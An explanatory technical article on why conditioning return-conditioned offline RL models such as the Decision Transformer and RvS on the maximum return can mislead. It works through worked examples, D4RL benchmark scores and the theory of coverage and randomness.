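# Why asking a return-conditioned model for the maximum return can mislead in offline reinforcement learning

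## How return-conditioned models are trained and prompted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning about choosing actions over time. At each step, a program called the agent receives a description of the current state, takes an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The environment then moves to its next state. For a simulated walking robot, the state is roughly the position and speed of its joints, the action is the torque at each motor, and most of the reward comes from moving forward. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The goal is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible on average.

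Most reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and has no contact with the environment until training is over. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital, which cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose, and a firm that inherits ten years of transaction logs and wants a better pricing rule without running new experiments. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy, and it is often a mixture of good and bad policies.

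Return-conditioned models learn to predict which action the behaviour policy took, given the state and the amount of reward that followed. At test time, the user specifies a large future reward, and the model outputs the action it predicts for that reward and the current state.

### Returns and returns-to-go

A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and rewards recorded in one episode. Its return is the sum of the rewards. For example, a four-step episode with rewards of 2, 0, 5 and 3 has a return of 10.

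The return-to-go at a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end,

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'},$$

where $T$ is the last step. In the example it is 10 at the first step, 8 at the second, 8 again at the third (the second step paid nothing) and 3 at the fourth. Nobody can know these numbers while the episode is running. A program fills them in afterwards, and so each one records what happened on that occasion, whether through good choices or good fortune.

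### The Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned this bookkeeping into a sequence-prediction task. A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models; it reads a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next from what came before. Chen and colleagues wrote each trajectory as a sequence with three tokens per step: the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, then the state $s_t$, then the action $a_t$. The four-step episode above becomes

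$$(10, s_1, a_1,\; 8, s_2, a_2,\; 8, s_3, a_3,\; 3, s_4, a_4).$$

Training draws short stretches of $K$ consecutive steps from the dataset, with $K = 20$ for the walking robots and 30 or 50 for Atari video games. Learned layers convert each return-to-go, state and action into a vector and add a second vector that encodes the step's place in the episode. A mask then restricts each position to the tokens before it. The network produces its guess for the action at the position of the state $s_t$, where it has the current return-to-go, the current state and the earlier history to work from, but not the answer $a_t$. For continuous actions such as torques, the loss is the squared error between the guess $\hat a_t$ and the recorded action,

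$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\lVert a_t - \hat a_t\rVert^2,$$

and for discrete actions such as joystick moves it is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for picking one option from a list.

No term in this loss favours high returns. A dreadful trajectory counts as much as an excellent one, and the model learns to imitate both, each under its own label. Any improvement over the behaviour policy has to come at test time, from the label that the user supplies. The test-time loop runs as follows:

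1. The user chooses a target return, and the environment supplies a starting state.
2. The model outputs an action, and the environment carries it out and pays a reward.
3. The program subtracts that reward from the target, adds the new target and the new state to the sequence, and goes back to step 2 until the episode ends.

Subtracting each reward from the target matches training, where the return-to-go also falls by the reward just received. If a user asks for a return of 12 and the rewards are 2, 0, 5 and 3, the model receives successive targets of 12, 10, 10 and 5. The episode ends with a return of 10, which is 2 short of the request, and the procedure doesn't check whether 12 was possible.

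When the requested return is reasonable, the method can work well even with poor data. In one test by Chen and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world passes through a room with a key, an empty room, and then a room with a door. Reaching the door pays a reward only if the agent picked up the key in the first room. The training data were 10,000 trajectories of random actions, and random behaviour succeeds 3.1% of the time. The return labels were enough for the Decision Transformer to pick out the good behaviour in this dataset, and it succeeded in 94.6% of episodes, compared with 1.6% for a model that imitated the data without return labels.

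### RvS, a simpler relative

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, asked how much of this machinery was necessary. The name stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. Their network is an ordinary feed-forward one with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. It has no memory of earlier steps: the input is the current state with one extra number attached. In the reward-based version that number is the average future reward per remaining step,

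$$\frac{1}{H-t+1}\sum_{t'=t}^{H} r_{t'},$$

where $H$ is the maximum episode length. (Another version replaces the number with a goal, such as a location in a maze.) The choice of $H$ matters more than it seems to. Emmons and colleagues found it important to use the same $H$ for every trajectory and to count the steps after an early ending as steps with zero reward, so that a robot that falls over early gets a low number. For the four-step episode above:

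| Step | Reward | Return-to-go | RvS input if the limit is 4 steps | RvS input if the limit is 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.43 |

### Where the idea came from

Both models descend from work published in 2019. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, which takes desired rewards as input and outputs actions, whereas conventional methods take actions as input and predict rewards. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that followed commands of the form "this much return in this many steps". Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, stated the central observation most clearly, that a mediocre trajectory is a perfect example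 of how to get a mediocre return. They hoped that a model trained this way would generalise to returns larger than those in its training data.

These early agents mostly kept collecting data as they trained. If the commanded return was too high, the resulting episode went into the training set labeled with the return it actually earned, and the next round of training could correct the error. Offline training can't make this correction because it collects no new episodes.

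### The D4RL benchmark

Most of the evidence about return-conditioned models comes from D4RL, a collection of offline datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, assembled together with simulators for testing the result. The tasks that matter most here use three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, whose job is to move forward. For each robot there are several datasets:

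- The medium dataset holds a million steps from a single policy whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early. According to Chen and colleagues, such a policy scores about a third as well as an expert.
- The medium-replay dataset holds everything that an agent recorded while it was learning, up to the point where it reached the medium level. It is varied and small, with about 200,000 steps for Hopper and 100,000 for each of the other two.
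- The medium-expert dataset mixes equal amounts of expert and weaker behaviour, two million steps in all.

Scores are scaled so that 0 is the average return of random actions and 100 is that of an expert, though a good policy can exceed 100. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) still describes D4RL as the field's default benchmark. It rebuilds D4RL's maze and manipulation tasks because the original datasets depend on software that nobody maintains. Its new locomotion datasets use stronger experts (by a factor of 1.49 on Walker2d), so a score of 100 on them isn't equivalent to 100 on the D4RL originals.

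D4RL, the benchmark on which return-conditioned models became known, hardly tests how they respond to high targets when returns depend partly on luck. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not explored random environments in depth, and *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) makes the same criticism of offline research generally, which had mostly used deterministic or nearly deterministic tasks. In such tasks, a high recorded return is almost always a sign of good actions.

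### Two methods to compare against

Behaviour cloning predicts the recorded action from the state alone, with no return label. One refinement is to discard the worse trajectories first. As a check on their own model, Chen and colleagues cloned only the top 10, 25 or 40% of the data by return. They pointed out that choosing the right percentage requires test runs in the environment, which strict offline learning forbids.

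Value-based methods take a different route. They estimate a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The usual training step moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ a discount factor slightly below 1. The maximum runs over all actions, including ones that never occur in the data. For those the network can only guess, and the maximum picks out the guesses that are too high. An agent with access to the environment would try the action and be disappointed. An offline agent passes the error back to earlier states.

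Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, countered this with a penalty. Their method, CQL, adds to the usual loss the term

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\right),$$

where $\mu$ favours the actions that currently look best. The term pushes their values down and pulls the values of recorded actions up. With $\alpha$ large enough, the estimated value of a policy is a lower bound on its true value.

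Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine's *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), avoids unseen actions altogether. It first fits a state value $V(s)$ to the better recorded actions using an expectile, an average that weights errors on one side more heavily. If two equally common actions have values 0 and 10, the plain average is 5. An expectile with weight 0.9 on the upper side solves $0.9(10-m) = 0.1m$ and gives 9. IQL then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$ with ordinary squared error. Finally, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, with extra weight on those whose $Q$ exceeds $V$.

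Kostrikov and colleagues separate the first two steps because the agent can choose its actions but not what the environment does next, so optimism is sensible only about actions. They average over the environment's transitions so that a "lucky" one is not mistaken for a good action. The returns-to-go in a Decision Transformer's training data are not averaged in this way.

Emmons and colleagues ran or collected scores for most of these methods on the three robots. The averages are:

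| Method | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 56.9 | 26.9 | 71.7 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 58.1 | 59.7 | 104.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 61.4 | 62.0 | 100.8 |
| RvS, conditioned on reward | 57.8 | 57.4 | 100.0 |
| CQL | 65.5 | 77.1 | 99.1 |

Top-10% cloning does about as well as either return-conditioned model, which suggests that on this benchmark, setting a high target largely amounts to selecting the high-return trajectories in the data. This similarity in performance depends on having plenty of data. On the Atari game Breakout, where Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the available recordings, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and top-10% cloning scored 28.5.

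The CQL row also revises an earlier comparison. Chen and colleagues reported a higher average than CQL across these nine datasets, 74.7 to 63.9, but they took CQL's scores from its original paper. Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on a repaired version of the data, and it averaged 80.6. Still, no method scores highest on every task. In the new maze tasks with a four-legged robot, Younis and colleagues measured 48.6 for IQL, 44.0 for top-10% cloning and 31.9 for CQL.

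### What people asked for

At test time, the user must choose what return to ask for. The tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard answer, which is to use the maximum. Schmidhuber had suggested a known upper bound on the possible reward or, if there is none, twice the highest total ever achieved.

Experimenters were careful about target returns from the start. Srivastava and colleagues evaluated their agents using the mean return of the best recent episodes as the target. They assumed that such returns were repeatable, but noted that this assumption fails in environments with arbitrary randomness. They also capped the running target, because negative rewards in one lunar-landing game kept raising it to levels that were unachievable from any state. For their reward-conditioned agents, Kumar and colleagues kept updating a distribution of targets, weighted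 towards high returns, and asked for its mean plus one standard deviation.

For the Decision Transformer, Chen and colleagues tried target returns of one, three and five times the highest return of any trajectory in the Atari training data. They settled on roughly one times that maximum for Breakout and Pong and five times for Qbert and Seaquest. For the robot tasks, they asked for expert-level returns, 3,600 for Hopper and 5,000 for Walker2d, regardless of which dataset the model was trained on. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target return separately for each task, from 40 on the weakest data to 110 on the medium-expert data.

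HalfCheetah was the exception among the robots. Chen and colleagues found that asking for a return of 6,000, about half of expert performance, worked better than asking for full expert performance, which they attributed to the comparatively low returns in the data. Results also do not change smoothly with the target. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, when Emmons and colleagues set RvS's target to 100, it achieved about 70, but with a target of 110 it achieved 105. A user who asks for the maximum return may get less than a more modest target would have produced.

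## What the model computes when it is asked for the maximum

Imperfect training explains some of these disappointing results, but a high target can produce them even when training is perfect. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a return-conditioned model learns which action the behaviour policy had usually taken in a given state when the target return followed. The user, however, wants to know which action will bring the highest return on average from that state.

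### The reweighting formula

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote the question about the past as a formula. They consider training that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which for discrete actions means minimising the cross-entropy. For each state $s$ and return-to-go $g$, the loss is lowest when the model gives every action exactly the frequency it has in the data, $P_\beta(a \mid s,g)$, where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. Bayes' rule then gives

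$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = P_\beta(a \mid s,g) = \frac{P_\beta(a,g \mid s)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)} = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}.$$

The factor $\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, whatever the return. $P_\beta(g \mid s,a)$ is how often the return $g$ follows that action, and $P_\beta(g \mid s)$ is how often $g$ follows from the state overall. The model therefore scales the behaviour policy's probability of each action up or down according to how much more or less common the requested return is after that action than from the state overall.

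Suppose one decision remains in an episode, and the episode's return will be either 10 or 0. The behaviour policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. The return is 10 after 5% of the left turns and 60% of the right turns, so it is 10 in 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 16% of all cases.

| Action | Behaviour policy | Chance of 10 after this action | Chance divided by the overall 16% | Model with a target of 10 |
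|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

The behaviour policy averages a return of 1.6. A model that samples from the last column averages 4.6, but always going right would average 6. The model still goes left a quarter of the time only because the behaviour policy went left so often. Taking the most probable action instead of sampling would fix this case, but it would fail if the behaviour policy had gone right only 5% of the time, because the model would then give left a probability of 61%.

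For continuous actions, the Decision Transformer uses a squared-error loss, which is lowest when the model outputs the average of the recorded actions. If left is a steering value of −1 and right is +1, the output that minimises the loss for a target of 10 is +0.5, an action the behaviour policy may never have taken.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a more extreme example of how little a perfect model may improve on the behaviour policy. Two slot machines pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the behaviour policy plays each equally often. Among the successful plays, 50.5% were on the better machine, so a model that imitates successful plays chooses it 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always playing the better machine.

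For tasks that end in success or failure, Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never does worse than the behaviour policy. In each state, the relative improvement is at least (σ/μ)², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the actions' success rates. For the slot machines, this bound is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001. Brun and Sun (2026) show in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating the update, with success rates recalculated for each new policy, converges to the best policy that uses only actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes. In the left-or-right example, the probability of going right would climb from 20% to 75%, then 97%, then 99.8%. Standard offline training performs only one such update.

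These results depend on there being only two outcomes. When an episode either succeeds or fails, the probability of success is also the expected return (counting success as 1 and failure as 0), so whatever makes success more likely is better on average. With many possible returns, the formula depends only on how often an action led to the requested return, not on how bad the other outcomes were. Russo therefore warns that defining success as a return above some threshold can produce a larger improvement in the chance of passing the threshold, which may not be what the user cares about.

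The formula also differs from the Q-functions of value-based methods, which estimate the return if good actions follow. $P_\beta(g \mid s,a)$ reflects what the behaviour policy did after taking $a$, including its mistakes, so a promising action that the policy nearly always followed with a blunder gets little weight.

### Four returns that people call the maximum

A user who asks for the maximum still has to choose a number, and "the maximum" can mean at least four different quantities. For example, a courier takes one of two roads each morning, and the reward is the number of parcels delivered that day. The courier always delivers 6 parcels on the main road. On the shortcut, the number depends on traffic: 2 parcels on 80% of days, 8 on 19% and 10 on the remaining 1%, for an average of 3.2. The records cover 50 days, split evenly between the roads, and happen to contain no 10-parcel day.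 The company handbook gives the average number of parcels delivered by an experienced courier, who takes the main road nine days out of ten.

| Quantity | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Luckiest possible return | The highest return that any actions and any luck could produce | 10 |
| Dataset maximum | The highest return of any recorded trajectory | 8 |
| Best expected return | The average return of the best policy | 6 |
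| Published expert score | The average return of some reference policy | 5.7 |

The user wants the policy that averages 6, and a target of 6 produces it. With a target of 8, a perfectly trained model would take the shortcut every day and average 3.2.

The luckiest possible return is at least as high as each of the other three quantities, and no expert can average more than the best expected return. The dataset maximum can be above or below the best expected return. Luck pushed it above in the courier's records, while a weak behaviour policy often keeps it low in robot datasets. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) observes that the maximum in these datasets is often far below the expert's return.

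The highest possible return and the best expected return are equal when every action has a deterministic effect and every episode starts in the same state. Under these conditions, the dataset maximum also equals them if at least one recorded trajectory is optimal, and so does the expert score if the expert is optimal. Chen and colleagues define the goal of reinforcement learning as maximising the expected return, but introduce their method with a model that generates the highest possible return. Their example is finding the shortest path through a fixed graph, where the two aims are the same because each move has a deterministic effect.

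A published D4RL score of 100 also means different things for different tasks. For the three walking robots, Fu and colleagues set it at the average return of an agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. For the ant mazes, the kitchen tasks and the driving simulator, they used an estimate of the highest possible score. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the raw expert returns, which are the same for every dataset of a given robot, however weak its trajectories. These returns are not ceilings, since the best runs in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) averaged far more, although differences between simulator versions may account for part of the gap.

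| Robot | Target used by Chen and colleagues | D4RL expert score | Best average in the 2026 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,600 | 3,234 | 4,286 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,592 | 8,798 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,000 | 12,135 | 21,400 |

The "expert-level" targets for Hopper and Walker2d were thus about 10% above the official expert scores, but well below what these robots may be able to achieve. The terminology in the literature is also confusing. Nguyen and colleagues use "maximum expert return" to mean the highest return over all trajectories, which is the luckiest possible return. They add that earlier work on return-conditioned models assumed this value was known.

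### The argument for asking for the maximum

Under the right conditions, a high target does lead to the best policy. The argument has four premises:

1. **Near-determinism.** An action in a given state nearly always has the same result, so actions that earned a return once will almost always earn it again.
2. **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy produces the target return with a probability of at least $\alpha$, which is greater than zero.
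3. **A correct and consistent target.** The target equals the best expected return from the starting state, and after each step it falls by exactly the reward received.
4. **Accurate learning.** The network has learned $P_\beta(a \mid s,g)$ for the states and targets that it will encounter.

The Decision Transformer's test-time loop keeps the target return consistent by subtracting each reward from it. A correct target is harder to set, because the user must know the best expected return before having a policy that achieves it. The target must also be correct for each starting state, but experimenters usually set one target for a whole environment. If the best possible return is 10 from some starting states and 7 from others, no trajectory in the data covers a fixed target of 10 from the states where the best is 7.

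A two-step episode shows why the premises are enough. At each step, the behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability. Going right and then left returns 10, and every other combination returns 4, so coverage of the target 10 is 1/4. At the first step, a return of 10 follows half of the right turns but only a quarter of all turns, so the formula doubles the probability of going right from 0.5 to 1. At the second step, after a right turn, a return of 10 follows every left turn but only half of all turns, so the formula doubles the probability of going left from 0.5 to 1. The model collects 10 in every episode, compared with a quarter of episodes under the behaviour policy.

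The two doublings multiply to 4, which is $1/\alpha$. This is no coincidence. If the environment is deterministic and the target consistent, the numerator of the formula's fraction at one step equals the denominator at the next. Over a whole episode of $H$ steps they cancel, and the probability that the model takes a particular sequence of actions is

$$\left[\prod_{t=1}^{H}\beta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]\cdot\frac{\mathbb{1}[\text{the sequence earns the target}]}{P_\beta(\text{target} \mid s_1)}.$$

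The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the model never takes a sequence of actions that misses the target.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues extend this reasoning to environments with a little randomness. In their Theorem 1, each reward lies between 0 and 1. In any state and for any action, there is a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ that the reward or the next state departs from a fixed rule. The starting state may be random. If the target is consistent and has coverage of at least $\alpha$, a perfectly trained model satisfies

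$$\mathbb{E}[\text{target return}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{achieved return}] \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

Part of this bound comes from unusual events at test time. The probability that one happens in an episode is at most $\varepsilon H$, and it can lower the return by at most $H$, so this part is $\varepsilon H^2$. Most of the rest comes from unusual events in the training data. Some recorded trajectories reached the target through such an event, and the reweighting can magnify their influence by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$.

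The theorem applies to any target with coverage, including a mediocre one, but two corollaries connect it to the best policy. In Corollary 1, the target is the return that an optimal policy would collect if nothing unusual happened. If $\alpha$ is the coverage of that target, the model's average return falls short of the best expected return by at most $\varepsilon(1/\alpha+3)H^2$. In the ideal case, covered by Corollary 2, the model's policy is optimal if $\varepsilon = 0$, coverage is positive, and the target equals the best expected return from every starting state.

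Coverage is a strong requirement because the behaviour policy must sometimes achieve the optimal return by itself. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that, as a result, a target that is both covered and consistent can't take the model beyond the best trajectory the behaviour policy could have produced. Value-based methods do not have this limit, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that they need neither near-determinism nor advance knowledge of the right target. However, the network must be able to represent the relevant value functions, a condition that is harder to interpret than accurate prediction of actions.

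### Why the guarantee fades at the top of the range

Coverage is usually lowest for the targets that users most want to set. In a dataset of 1,000 trajectories, typically only one achieves the maximum return, which suggests an $\alpha$ of about 0.001. Nguyen and colleagues found that returns in offline datasets cluster at the low end. *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise shows mostly low-return trajectories in its histograms of the medium-replay data. The medium-expert data are an exception, with two peaks and many high-return examples from the expert trajectories.

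The walking robots' rewards vary continuously, so two trajectories almost never have exactly the same return. Taken literally, $\alpha$ is therefore zero for every target, and the theorem does not apply. A sensible reading is to count trajectories with returns close to the target and rely on the network to interpolate between them. If the target is beyond any return the behaviour policy could produce, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

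When the environment is deterministic, $\varepsilon$ and the bound are both zero, however small $\alpha$ is. Rare returns are then a problem only because they are harder to learn from. In the key-and-door task, where successes are rare in the data, training on 1,000 trajectories instead of 10,000 lowered the Decision Transformer's success rate from 94.6% to 71.8%.

With even slight randomness, a small $\alpha$ makes the bound useless. Take episodes of 10 steps, so that returns lie between 0 and 10, and let one action in a thousand have an unusual result:

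| Coverage $\alpha$ | Largest shortfall that the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 10.2 |
| 0.001 | 100.2 |

No shortfall can exceed 10, so the bounds in the last two rows rule nothing out. In general, the bound is informative only if $\alpha$ is greater than roughly $\varepsilon H$, which is approximately the chance that something unusual happens during an episode (here 1%). If the requested return is rarer than that, unusual events could account for every trajectory that achieved it. The model would then imitate the actions that came before those events, whether or not those actions were good. If episodes last 1,000 steps and each step has a one-in-a-million chance of an unusual result, the bound is uninformative for any return that the behaviour policy achieves less than once in a thousand episodes.

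A better proof could not remove the dependence on $\varepsilon/\alpha$. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a one-step environment that has a single action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The return of 1 is in the data, with coverage $\varepsilon$, and a user may reasonably ask for it. The model can only take the one action, so its average return is $\varepsilon$.

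## High returns that came from luck

When several actions are available, asking for a high return can lead the model to choose the wrong one. High-return trajectories often result partly from good actions and partly from luck, and the model can repeat only the actions. Unlimited data and a perfect network do not solve this, because the extra trajectories contain luck in the same proportions.

### The gambling environment

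The best-known example comes from *You Can't Count on Luck*. Each episode lasts one step, and the agent has three actions. A large gamble pays 5 or −15 with equal probability, a small gamble pays 1 or −6 with equal probability, and a safe action always pays 1. The behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time, so 600 typical episodes look like this:

| Action | Times taken | Returns | Average return |
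|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 200 | 5 in 100 episodes, −15 in 100 | −5 |
| Small gamble | 200 | 1 in 100 episodes, −6 in 100 | −2.5 |
| Safe action | 200 | 1 in all 200 | 1 |

The best policy always takes the safe action, and its average return is 1. Suppose the user knows this and asks for exactly 1. The data contain 300 episodes with that return: 200 in which the agent took the safe action and 100 in which the small gamble paid off. A perfectly trained model reproduces these proportions. It gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

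$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

The 100 small gambles that lost 6 don't make the model less likely to choose the small gamble when it is conditioned on a return of 1, because they have a different return label and every small gamble labelled 1 won.

If the user asks for 5, the largest payoff, the model takes the large gamble every time, because only that gamble ever pays 5. This averages −5, worse than the −2.17 the behaviour policy gets by picking actions at random.

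| Target | What the model does | Behaviour policy's chance of hitting the target | Model's chance of hitting it | Model's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always the large gamble | 1/6 | 1/2 | −5 |
| 1 | Safe action 2/3, small gamble 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | −0.17 |
| −6 | Always the small gamble | 1/6 | 1/2 | −2.5 |
| −15 | Always the large gamble | 1/6 | 1/2 | −5 |

Asking for the best possible outcome produces the same policy as asking for the worst. For every target, the model hits the requested return more often than the behaviour policy did. But a user who asks for 5 presumably wants a high return and, if the model misses that target, would much rather get 1 than −15. Russo warned about this mismatch between the event that defines success and the average return that the user cares about.

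A trained network's results roughly match the arithmetic. *You Can't Count on Luck* reports a test in which a return-conditioned transformer learned from 100,000 steps of random play. Its best average return was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs. CQL, the value-based method, averaged 1.0 on the same data. The paper's project page also describes tests in which the return-conditioned agent did not improve as the dataset grew.

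Taking the most probable action instead of sampling would select the safe action for a target of 1, unless the behaviour policy had taken the small gamble more than twice as often as the safe action. It would make no difference for a target of 5, because the model gives the large gamble a probability of 1.

### What the model can and cannot repeat

Selecting trajectories by their return changes how often each action appears, as the reweighting formula describes. It also changes how the environment appears to behave. If $s'$ stands for what the environment does next, including the reward it pays, Bayes' rule gives

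$$P_\beta(s' \mid s,a,g) = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s,a,s')}{P_\beta(g \mid s,a)}.$$

The first factor is the environment's true transition probability. The fraction is greater than 1 for events that make the return $g$ more likely, so the selected trajectories contain these events more often than the environment produces them. At test time, the model still uses its reweighted actions, but the environment follows $P(s' \mid s,a)$.

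In the gambling environment, one episode in six returns 5. Selecting only those episodes raises the share that return 5 sixfold. A factor of three comes from the action, because all the selected episodes take the large gamble, compared with a third of the full dataset. The other factor of two comes from luck, because the slot machine pays out in every selected episode, which normally happens half the time. The model reproduces only the choice of action, so it collects 5 in half of its episodes and −15 in the rest.

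*You Can't Count on Luck* includes a proof that this is the general obstacle. With unlimited data, a model can achieve a covered target in every episode if and only if the fraction above equals 1 throughout the episode. This means that once the history and actions are known, knowing that the episode will reach the target must reveal nothing more about what the environment will do next. A deterministic environment always satisfies this condition because the history and actions determine its next state. The gambling environment violates it for all four targets, and no policy could generate the episodes that the model learns from.

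### A sure thing that loses to a long shot

This can matter even in mildly random environments. Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave a one-step example where one action always returns $1-\varepsilon$ and the other returns 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the choice is between a certain 0.99 and a 1% chance of 1.

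The highest return in the dataset is 1, and only the long shot produces it, so a model with a target of 1 never takes the sure thing. Its average return is 0.01, while the behaviour policy averages 0.5 and the best policy 0.99. The environment is nearly deterministic under the definition in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem, because the long shot returns 0 in 99% of cases and the sure thing's return never varies. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee here, because the target's coverage is only 0.005. The bound therefore allows a shortfall of about 2, although no shortfall can exceed 1.

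If the user asks for 0.99 instead of 1, the model always takes the sure thing, because only the sure thing returns exactly 0.99. This raises the average return from 0.01 to 0.99, and the gap grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. But the user would have to know that 0.99 was a good target and that a return of 1 came from luck. The return labels alone don't show this, since both returns look excellent.

Collecting more data with the model would not expose the mistake either. Suppose the user runs the model with a target of 1, labels the new episodes and trains again. Every new episode with a return of 1 is another unlikely success, so the policy does not change. It already maximizes the chance of a return of exactly 1, which is the wrong objective.

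### A case that no target can fix

Lower targets help when some return in the data belongs mainly to the good action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which none does. Both actions pay either 1 or 0. The good action pays 1 with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the bad action with probability $\varepsilon$, but the behaviour policy takes the good action only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 10,000 episodes divide as follows:

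| Action | Times taken | Return of 1 | Return of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Bad | 9,900 | 99 | 9,801 |

Half of the 198 successes came from the bad action, which rarely succeeds but which the behaviour policy took far more often than the good one. With a target of 1, the model therefore takes the good action only half the time and averages 0.5, although always taking the good action would average 0.99. With a target of 0, it almost always takes the bad action and averages about 0.01. The data contain no other returns, so there is no better target to try. Asking for 0.99, the best expected return, doesn't help because no episode returned it.

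Still, 0.5 is much better than the behaviour policy's average of 0.02. Russo's result for tasks that end in success or failure applies here, so exact conditioning on success cannot do worse than the behaviour policy. The result does not cover the example of the sure thing and the long shot, where three different returns are possible and the model does 50 times worse than the policy it learned from.

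A second round of training on new data would help, as in the earlier example of turning left or right, but offline training doesn't allow one. If the model collected another 10,000 episodes with a target of 1, it would take each action about 5,000 times. The good action would produce about 4,950 successes and the bad one about 50, so a model trained on these episodes would take the good action 99% of the time.

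Repeatedly collecting new data with a target of 1 would also help in the gambling environment. The model's probability of gambling would fall from a third to a fifth and then to a ninth. With a target of 5, the model would keep gambling however much data it collected.

### Repeated training can also fail

Upside-down reinforcement learning was designed to collect new data as it trains, but Schmidhuber's 2019 proposal still treated probabilistic environments separately. In these environments, the program would keep an estimate of the average reward for each action in each state, and label past behaviour with sums of these averages instead of the rewards actually received. In the gambling environment, the labels would be −5, −2.5 and 1, and only the safe action would match a request for 1. Where luck also affects the next state, Schmidhuber suggested computing the averages by dynamic programming,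 the technique behind value-based methods. Later implementations mostly used the actual rewards, even in environments with some randomness.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) showed that the plain version of upside-down reinforcement learning can get stuck below the best policy no matter how long it trains. In the paper's example, an agent receives a command to reach state 0 or state 1, each equally often, and can take only one action. Action 0 leads to state 0 with 60% probability and to state 1 otherwise. For action 1, the probabilities are reversed. The best policy takes the action that matches the command and succeeds 60% of the time.

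Suppose the agent starts with this perfect policy and runs 1,000 episodes:

| Action | Times taken | Ended in state 0 | Ended in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 300 |

Training then labels each episode with the state it reached, whatever the original command was. Of the 500 episodes that ended in state 0, 300 used action 0, so the new policy responds to a command for state 0 by taking action 0 only 60% of the time. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, so one round of training has made the best policy worse. A random policy, which succeeds 50% of the time, improves to the same 52%, and further rounds don't change either result. "Diverge" in the title therefore means moving away from the best policy, not growing without limit.

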